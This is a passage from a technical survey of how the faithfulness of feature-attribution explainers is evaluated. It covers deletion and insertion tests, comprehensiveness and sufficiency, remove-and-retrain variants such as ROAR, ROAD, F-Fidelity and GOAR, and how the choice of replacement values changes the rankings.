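The sliding-window method hides one square of the image at a time and uses the drop in the output as the weight. RISE was best in every column, but it computes its weights by setting pixels to zero, as the deletion score also does. GradCAM never runs the classifier on an altered image. RISE's lead over GradCAM may therefore come partly from measuring nearly the same thing as the test.

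*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion scores improve as a heatmap gets sharper. Insertion scores improve when it is more spread out, because the restored pixels then include some of the secondary evidence. This would explain why RISE does especially well on insertion, while the explainer introduced in that paper does best on deletion. The paper argues that deletion is preferable because its altered images stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image. However, full deletion also ends at an arbitrary image, so the argument applies mainly to the early steps. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies go through all the pixels, but others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

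### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

With text, testers often remove a whole set of words at once. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words an explainer selects. DeYoung and colleagues define the two scores of their ERASER benchmark as

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the four-word review, selecting "excellent" and "funny" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. For this model the two scores always add up to 0.85, so they rank any two selections the same way. For the film-review model with three rules, they ranked selections differently.

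To score an explainer that gives every word a weight, a tester has to decide how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset. To avoid depending on one number, they also select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, as AOPC does. Comprehensiveness then takes five extra runs per document. Deleting each word in turn would take thousands on the trial reports, which average 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words).

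These are their averaged scores on four of the seven tasks:

| Task | Score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Claims that a text supports or refutes | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
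| Questions that need several sentences | Comprehensiveness | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME is best in every row, though like RISE it gets its weights by deleting parts of the input. Attention does nearly the same as random on the claims and has worse sufficiency than random on the last task.

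LIME's negative sufficiency on the questions means that the model was more confident when given only the selected words than when given the whole text. The rest of the text may have counted against the prediction, or the model may behave strangely on fragments. The score does not show which.

On the trial reports, where the model's F1 was only 0.429, every explainer's comprehensiveness was between −0.002 and 0.046, compared with −0.001 for random words. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that explainers are hard to tell apart when the model performs badly. They present both scores as a starting point and consider the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

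### Language models

A language model doesn't choose from a few classes, so a tester must decide which output to measure. The simplest choice is the probability of one token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests its explainer on six models, from GPT-2 Large to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its "disruption" test zeroes the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) of the K most important tokens and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token. Its "recovery" test zeroes the embeddings of all the other tokens instead. The two tests are the same as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively.

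For longer answers, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows a whole chain of reasoning written by a model that reads both images and text. It keeps the original answer fixed and computes

f = exp( (1/n) · Σₜ log pₜ ),

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to the t-th token of that answer. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a long answer does not score lower just for being long. It then rescales the deletion curve to run from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the fully deleted one:

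rₖ = min over j ≤ k of (fⱼ − f_K)/(f₀ − f_K),

where K is now the last step. Rescaling makes curves from different answers easier to compare. Taking the minimum means that the curve can never rise, so a step that makes the original answer more likely leaves no trace. Such steps are quite possible here, because the tokens are sorted by the absolute size of their weights, which puts strong evidence against the answer near the front.

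*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open model's explanations hold for a closed one. It points out that deleting the question or the system prompt removes the task, while deleting a sentence from a passage removes a piece of evidence. Deleting part of a system prompt changed the models' internal activations a great deal but their answers very little. The effects of deletions agreed more between two models for sentences than for single words, with medians of 0.451 and 0.168 on the paper's measure.

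*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six models but only seven prompts. It warns that the results depend on how the tester deletes a token, so explainers should be compared using the same deletion method.

### Controlling how much text remains

Even with the same deletion procedure, a comparison of explainers can be unfair if one leaves the model with more text than another. Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in two measures from Zhao and Shan (2024) and proposed a correction in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

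The older measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, were designed to avoid the broken texts that result from cutting out the top-ranked words. They treat each weight as a probability between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, the tester keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, the tester sets the embedding to zero with that probability. Both tests measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change and divide this by the change from zeroing the entire input.

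However, the number of words that remain in the sufficiency test then depends on the average weight. On film reviews with a Llama model, Value Zeroing, an explainer that zeroes one token at a time inside the model, kept 8 words on average. Attention and the gradient methods kept 17 to 21. Huang and Chan's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, kept 62, and random weights kept 80. Because they kept so much text, random weights got a better sufficiency score (0.132) than every method except Grad-ELLM (0.138).

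Huang and Chan raise every weight to the same power α, chosen so that the average weight, and therefore the expected share of retained words, equals a set value π. For example, weights of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7, and their order stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings each, and take the area under the resulting curve.

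Huang and Chan tested a Llama and a Mistral model on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. With the corrected scores, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, and no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Most methods beat random weights only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the explainers rank the top words badly.

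A repeat with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave average comprehensiveness scores of 0.420 for Grad-ELLM and 0.416 for plain attention. Random weights scored 0.377, ahead of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. Grad-ELLM's small lead is also doubtful because Huang and Chan gave it the best-scoring number of layers for each dataset and model, but left most of the other methods at their default settings.

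The methods ranked differently when Huang and Chan ran an ordinary deletion test. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted class changed, so a larger area under the resulting curve is better. Value Zeroing did best on the smaller Llama, with an average area of 0.286 against 0.231 for a random order, and attention did best on Mistral. On film reviews with Llama, the plain gradient (0.168) and integrated gradients (0.169) did worse than random (0.177). In the matching insertion test on Llama, Grad-ELLM did worse than six of the seven other explainers. Huang and Chan explain that Grad-ELLM gives many words similar weights, so a little noise can change their order.

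### Tables

When the input is a table row, a tester can remove whole columns. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains a language model that reads each row as a list of column names and values. The test, run on an income dataset and a heart disease dataset, deletes these pairs one by one and tracks the probability of the original prediction, which fell sharply. One of the comparison rankings came from SHAP weights for XGBoost, a different model trained on the same kind of data. Beating that ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, since an accurate explanation of one model need not fit another.

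Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) are more explicit about the limits of their test in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. Their model, TICL³, uses a large pretrained network to find training rows similar to the new one, then fits a linear formula that makes the prediction. The formula's terms are the explanation. The test replaces up to ten columns with their training averages, in order of weight, and tracks the probability of the original class.

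They call this "a deployment-oriented benchmark rather than a test of causal relevance". After each replacement they rerun the entire system, which may then pick other similar rows and fit a different formula. The fall in probability therefore reflects how the whole system would respond to the altered row in use, while the explanation covers only the original formula. They add that deletion cannot show whether an explanation has identified the features that generate the labels in real data, because those features are unknown.

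Their score is the rank correlation between the number of columns replaced and the total fall so far. It is 1 if every replacement lowers the probability further, however slightly. For the four-word review, the score is 0.95 for the best order, because removing "today" last changes nothing, and 1 for the worst order, in which the total falls are 0, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.85. The score mainly penalises an explainer for ranking a feature highly when removing it raises the output.

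Eisenberg and colleagues explained 50 rows from each of ten datasets, and 422 of the 500 gave a valid score for every method. All ten methods explained TICL³:

| Method | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 0.534 |
| TICL³'s own formula | 0.470 |
| INVASE | 0.458 |
| Input × gradient | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.449 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.446 |
| L2X | 0.441 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.417 |
| FastSHAP | 0.408 |
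| KernelSHAP | 0.384 |

REAL-X, which learns to select features, came first on this test but last on another, which checks how well a simple classifier can reproduce TICL³'s predictions from the selected features alone. The classifier matched 50.0% of the predictions for REAL-X, compared with 88.6% for TICL³'s own formula. The three gradient methods ran on a substitute network because TICL³ has no usable gradient, and the researchers did not measure how well that network matched TICL³.

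The choice of model also affected the score. A simpler model can be easier to explain by this measure but make worse predictions. A version of TICL³ with a single formula for the whole dataset had a correlation of 0.610, against 0.530 for the full version, but its accuracy was 76.1% instead of 89.9%.

### What the test offers and what it assumes

A deletion test needs no labels because it uses only the model's own predictions. It works as well on wrong predictions as on right ones, and an unusual feature such as a copyright tag counts as relevant if removing it changes the output. The test also needs no access to the model's internal workings, so it can be used on any model that accepts altered inputs and reports a probability or a score. Most of the work is running the model, which takes anywhere from a few runs per document for comprehensiveness to the millions of runs that Samek and colleagues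 needed.

But the tester has to assume that removing an important feature changes the prediction. This assumption fails for the decision tree described earlier when a review contains both "excellent" and "wonderful". The curve stays flat until both words are removed, so it doesn't depend on which of the two an explainer ranks first.

The tester also has to assume that the output fell because the model lost information, and not because it reacted to the gap itself.

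Finally, the best possible score is usually unknown. With four words, a tester can try all 24 orders and find that the maximum is 0.59. With 100 patches there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders, too many to try, so the tester can show that one explainer does better than another, or better than chance, but not how close an explainer comes to the best possible ranking.

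## Deletion followed by retraining or realistic replacement

An image with gray holes is unlike anything an ordinary classifier saw during training, so the classifier's output may fall for that reason alone. This difference between altered and training inputs, known as distribution shift, is the main objection to deletion tests on an unchanged model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.68% on the original test photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New copies of the network, trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, correctly classified 63.53% of the altered test photographs. Lost information therefore explains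 at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points by which the original network's accuracy fell.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Train a network on the original data and run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-weight pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average color.
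3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy is better for the explainer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other shares of pixels, and train several networks for each share, because results vary between training runs.

The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods of ranking pixels on three image collections, removing five different shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The two tests required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. The reverse test was less useful because the methods' scores were all close together.

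They first checked ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each input is a list of 16 numbers,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label is 1 if z is positive. The lists a and d are fixed, and only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four features carry information about the label. The disturbance η affects all 16 features, and ε is separate noise for each. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With ROAR, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, which is exactly the 12 uninformative ones.

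However, this ranking is the worst only if "relevant" means informative about the label. The 12 features are suppressors, like the ones described earlier, and the fitted model generally uses them to cancel η. The fall without retraining therefore reflects the model's use of these features. The example shows that ROAR finds the features that carry information about the label, which may not be the ones the original model used.

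### Results for popular explainers

The table gives the average accuracy (%) of the retrained networks after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
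| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Like the plain gradient and integrated gradients, it did worse here than a random order and worse than an edge filter that does not use the network. Hooker and colleagues report that this held at every share of pixels removed, though their figures contain small exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, for instance, guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three datasets.

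SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute 15 explanations of noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations without squaring them, did no better than random and often did worse than a single explanation.

Part of the difference comes from the sign of the weights. The poor explainers ranked pixels from the largest positive weight to the largest negative one, so pixels that were strong evidence against a class were removed last. Squaring a single explanation puts such pixels near the top, and this alone made the three basic methods slightly better than random. It does not explain why averaging squared explanations gave much larger gains, a question Hooker and colleagues left for future work. They noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects,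 while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### A new model and redundant features

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, which the explainer never explained. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This seems reasonable, but a correct explanation can still get a poor score. Suppose a network recognises horses by a copyright tag, as the Fisher vector classifier did. An accurate explainer ranks the tag first, and ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise the horse instead, so its accuracy hardly changes.

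Redundant features hide one another's importance in ROAR, as in plain deletion, because the retrained model can use whichever is left. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing many different fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur when the last of a redundant group disappears. They also warn that when a model ignores some of its inputs, as a very small decision tree can, ROAR may make a random ranking appear to beat the best possible one unless the tester computes new explanations after each round of training.

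*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) does this for text, under the name Recursive ROAR. If a review contains both "excellent" and "wonderful", the first round might mask "excellent". The retrained model then has to use "wonderful", so a good explainer ranks that word first and the next round masks it. The extra rounds are practical for small networks and for RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model, but not with slow explainers such as SHAP, which would have to explain every training example again. According to the paper, the test is also difficult to apply to larger language models.

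Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the objection that led to ROAR. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output. Asking what the output would have been if the model had been familiar with such inputs is asking about a different model.

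They also object that unfamiliar inputs can make explanations misleading. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The model never saw that symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends on its random starting weights and the developer's choice of settings. Every explanation of this model compares its prediction with that arbitrary output. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so they would misread these explanations.

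### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining also introduces a problem, because the new network can learn from the location of the deleted pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network trained to detect whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, so ROAR covers it in gray. The new network can then solve the task by detecting which side is gray, so its accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score.

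They describe the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the pattern of deleted pixels) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the last is the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal.

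In the left-or-right task, both sides are equally common, so the class carries 1 bit of information. If the background is uninformative, the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class, so I(C; M) is 1 bit. Gray pixels make the mask obvious, so the last term is 0, and the new network can classify every image correctly. If the replaced pixels couldn't be identified, the last term would be 1 bit, and the network could only guess.

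Rong and colleagues measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the average color.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the filled pixels harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Since neighbors may be missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by checking whether they exactly equal the weighted average of their neighbors.

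When Rong and colleagues filled in removed pixels with the average color and retrained, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients went from worst to best of its family when the most relevant pixels were removed first. The squared and VarGrad versions, which had done very well in ROAR, ranked below plain integrated gradients. Rankings of the guided backpropagation family were less clear-cut, and the two removal orders still gave somewhat different rankings.

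The new filling also made retraining mostly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the filling was the average color. Testing one explainer took 33 seconds without retraining and 3,903 seconds with it. ROAD depends on neighboring pixels being similar, so it does not carry over to text or tables. The evidence for it is mainly that different versions of the test give similar rankings, which could all be wrong.

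### Smooth maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an explainer's ROAR score can improve even when its weight maps gain no information about the model. They took finished weight maps and either blurred them or replaced each weight with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model, the image or the label, so neither can add such information. Blurring still lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the largest nearby weight did so in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76.

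They also prove that the ROAR score can improve while explanations lose their information about the model. Suppose an input consists of two coin flips and its label is the first. An explainer that points to the first flip for some models and the second for others shows which kind of model it is explaining. When it points to the second, ROAR leaves the first in place, and the retrained model is always right. If every explanation instead points to the first flip, the retrained model can only guess. This gives the best possible ROAR score, although the explanation is now the same for every model.

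Blurring might also help legitimately, because averaging neighboring weights can remove noise and improve the ranking. But another experiment shows that the shape of the removed region affects retrained accuracy even when the ranking contains no information about the model. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total size from bird photographs. With half of each image removed, retrained accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 61.95% and 5.33%.

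Scattered random pixels are therefore an easy baseline to beat for any explainer that highlights compact regions. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' images, so some of their large advantage may come from the shape of the removed region. Measuring how much would require comparing them with random regions of a similar shape. Song and colleagues found that the roughness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy within each combination of dataset and share of pixels removed. They recommend reporting the roughness of each explainer's maps along with its score.

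### Replacing words with a language model

A tester can also avoid holes by filling them with plausible content. For text, an obvious tool is BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined an explainer called input marginalization, which uses BERT. To weight a word, it replaces the word with BERT's suggestions and averages the explained model's outputs, giving more influence to likelier suggestions. The weight is the difference between this average and the original output, on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes the word and measures the change in output.

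An earlier study had found that input marginalization did better on a deletion test that also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues ran both kinds of test. The table shows the area under the output curve, where lower is better.

| Data | Test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| | Words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
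| Sentence pairs | Words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| | Words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each explainer did better on the test that altered the text the way the explainer did. Pham and colleagues then used ROAR on the film reviews, with deletion and with BERT's replacements. The only significant difference favored leave-one-out. When they deleted 10% of the words and retrained the model, accuracy was 74.59% if the words were those ranked highest by leave-one-out, 76.22% if they were ranked highest by input marginalization, and 89.22% if they were chosen at random.

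Pham and colleagues trace the weakness of input marginalization to predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in its original position. The replacement is almost always the same word, so the output does not change and "hot" gets a weight near zero. The weight stayed near zero even when they randomised the last layer of the classifier three times. A test that uses realistic replacements can have the same problem if the language model puts the deleted word back. In their version of ROAR, this left at most about 1% of sentences unchanged.

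Realistic replacement was more useful when many words were missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, but deleting about half the words, as LIME does when it makes its copies, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in those copies, LIME's ROAR scores improved slightly but consistently, though its agreement with the words people had marked did not improve. This approach requires many runs of a second large model, whose biases also affect the result.

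### Training with random gaps

Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on texts with missing words. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. They choose these words at random, because running an explainer on every training text would be too slow. The same model is then used for predictions and for the deletion test, so the test applies to the model that people use, and it can score a single explanation. This training doubles the number of inputs in each batch and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

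*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar method for RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. A statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer unusual for the model. However, a developer has to adopt this training before deployment. Applying it later would produce a different model, whose explanations need not hold for the original.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accept that limitation and train a copy of the finished model for use in the test. F-Fidelity has two parts:

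- It fine-tunes the copy on inputs from which it has removed features at random, up to a fixed share β of the input.
- To test an explanation, it removes a random part of the highest-weight features and measures how often the copy's prediction becomes wrong, averaged over several random draws. It never removes more than the share β.

Suppose that an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 10%, and the explanation selects 400 pixels. Removing half the selection would take out 200 pixels, which exceeds the limit of 100, so F-Fidelity removes only 100 of the 400, chosen at random. The copy was trained on images with that many pixels missing. The same copy works for all explainers, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. The explainer also doesn't affect which pixels are missing from the copy's training images, so the copy cannot learn to predict the class from the shape of the gaps.

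Checking such a test requires explainers whose true order of quality is known. Zheng and colleagues made them by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into the output of an established explainer, assuming that each step makes it worse. They then checked whether a test ranks the six versions correctly. In the table, −1 means the test gave the right order when it removed the most relevant features first, and 1 means it gave the reverse order. Partial removal uses F-Fidelity's random removal on the original model, without the fine-tuning or the limit β.

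| Images | Explainer | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity was the most reliable, but partial removal did as well in three of the four rows, so the fine-tuning mattered mainly for GradCAM on CIFAR-100. In that case, ROAR ranked the six versions of the map almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest near the top. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the mask and possible problems with training. The result is also hard to explain by a simple preference for smooth maps, since the undamaged GradCAM map was the smoothest of the six. The effect of shape on ROAR probably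 differs between datasets.

On two text datasets, plain deletion already ranked the versions almost perfectly, and F-Fidelity did not improve on it. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that a tester first remove random features and use plain deletion if the model's accuracy barely drops.

They also prove that F-Fidelity can be used to find how many features an explanation should contain. The proof assumes that features fall into groups of equal influence and that the explainer ranks the groups correctly. As the tester enlarges the selection, the score rises until the selection includes the whole of the most influential group. Once the number of removed features reaches the limit β, enlarging the selection further only adds weaker features to the draw, so the score falls. The score therefore peaks at the size of the most influential group, unless that group is too small for the limit to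 have taken effect.

### Moving or regenerating the input

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that deleting whole pixels is too crude. They made artificial data with 64 features, in which one class centers on 1 in every feature and the other on −1. Almost any single feature is enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy stays high until nearly all the features are removed, whatever the order. They explained a network with the gradient, which points in the right direction for these data, and mixed the gradient with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result for all the mixtures.

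GOAR treats an explanation as a direction instead of a ranking. It subtracts the weights from the input, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. It then adds some noise and removes anything unnatural with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy inputs into realistic ones. It trains a new network on the results and counts the inputs that the network has misclassified at any point as the shift grows. The count is cumulative because a large enough shift can make the classes distinguishable again. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every explainer looked worse than random, since the new network learned to recognise traces of the subtracted weights.

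On the artificial data, GOAR gave better scores to explanations closer to the true direction. Park and colleagues also compared it with reference explanations from simple models, such as logistic regression, on tabular data. On a census income dataset, the correlation between how many of the true top features an explainer identified and how well it scored was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR. GOAR's agreement with the reference may partly arise because gradient explanations do well on both. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, and following the gradient is also an efficient way to move an input towards another class.

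The plain gradient and SmoothGrad performed best in GOAR on both images and tables, though both did worse than random in ROAR. This fits Samek and colleagues' point that a gradient shows how to change the input, not which parts the network needs. Park and colleagues accept erasing pixels as reasonable if the purpose is only to rank them. GOAR needs a suitable diffusion model, which may fail to remove smooth, large-scale traces, and it still requires retraining for every explainer.

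*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) regenerates the input without retraining the six detectors it tests, which flag unusual events, such as robberies, in security footage. The method describes each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, deletes part of the graph, and uses a diffusion model to rebuild the features that the detectors take as input. Deleting the chains that lead to an outcome changed all six detectors' scores far more than deleting the same number of random parts, although both deletions moved the features by about the same distance. This control addresses distribution shift more directly than a random deletion order does, because it matches the size of the change in the features as well as the number of deleted parts.

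The generator can still create the effect that the test is supposed to measure. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained theirs only to reconstruct the original features. With a generator also trained to make the altered versions differ, the detectors' scores followed how far the features had moved. They did train the graph encoder to make the altered versions differ, and without that objective, targeted and random deletions had indistinguishable effects.

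## How the settings of a deletion test change its verdict

Running a deletion test requires choosing what replaces the deleted features, how much to delete at a time, in which order, and where to stop. Several studies have repeated the test with different choices to see whether the same explainers still rank highest.

### Two features and two replacement values

The replacement value can decide the result even for a model that is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The model f = 3a + b outputs 9 when a = 1 and b = 6. If the tester deletes a feature by setting it to zero, deleting a lowers the output by 3 and deleting b lowers it by 6. If the tester instead replaces the feature with its average in the training data, and the averages are 0 for a and 5 for b, deleting a still lowers the output by 3, but deleting b lowers it by only 1.

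Two simple explainers disagree about this model. The gradient gives a and b weights of 3 and 1, so it ranks a first. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 3 and 6, so it ranks b first. These are their AOPC scores, where higher is better:

| Replacement values | Gradient (a first) | Gradient × input (b first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
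| a = 0, b = 5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Both explainers are correct, because a value of 6 for b is far from zero but close to the average, and how much b mattered depends on what the tester compares it with. In any linear model, replacing the value xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, so the replacement value is part of the test's definition of relevance.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that zero replacement favors explainers that rank the features of a linear model by coefficient times value. These include gradient × input, RISE, integrated gradients and deleting one feature at a time. If the tester adds random noise to a feature instead of overwriting it, the output changes by the feature's coefficient times the noise, regardless of the feature's value. The researchers conclude that the plain gradient and its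 smoothed version, SmoothGrad, are the best explainers in this case.

The second proof contains a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so on average it raises each feature by a half. In the example, adding noise to a first raises the output from 9 to 10.5, while adding it to b first raises it only to 9.5. The test treats a low output as good, so the gradient's order gets the worst score rather than the best. It would get the best score if the tester measured the size of the change. The broader point still holds, because the change depends only on the coefficients when the tester adds noise, but not when the tester replaces features with zero.

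### A range of replacement values on photographs

Picard and colleagues also ran deletion tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 15 explainers and over 2,000 images. They tried four kinds of replacement for the deleted pixels: random noise, a single value (zero, the mean or the median), local changes such as averaging or shuffling nearby pixels, and changes that preserve only part of the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the explainers changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favored a particular explainer.

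Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. To find out why, the researchers measured how far each altered image was from the training data, using the distance between the network's internal activations for that image and for the nearest reference image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it.

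They explain that an insertion test starts with a very unfamiliar image, so explainers score well mainly when their first few pixels quickly make the image recognisable. This would be similar for any starting image. Part of the difference between insertion and deletion tests is probably arithmetic, since the area under a curve grows fastest where the output is high. In a deletion test, the output is high at the beginning, when the photograph is nearly intact, but in an insertion test it can be high long before the photograph is complete. Insertion rankings could therefore be stable but wrong, although the distance measure does not prove that they are wrong.

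Deletion was as unstable with a vision transformer as with ResNet-50 in a test of nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, and insertion became slightly unstable too. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which made the rankings of six explainers more consistent. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 explainers and 10 replacements, and the ranking still depended on the replacement. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues had left out replacements that remove a lot of information.

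A good replacement should remove information without making the image unfamiliar to the network. None of the standard replacements did both, and those that removed more information generally moved the image further from the training data. The network still confidently predicted some class for many images made up entirely of replacement values. An area that looks blank to a person may therefore still influence the network's prediction.

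Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model may replace both the snow and the dog with snow, much as BERT often puts a deleted word back. Picard and colleagues therefore want a replacement that does not depend on the image being tested. They search for an image with the frequency content of natural photographs that produces zero activations just before the network's last layer. This image differs between networks. It removed more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data, but the researchers did not check whether it ranks explainers correctly on a model with a known answer.

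### Single pixels or whole regions

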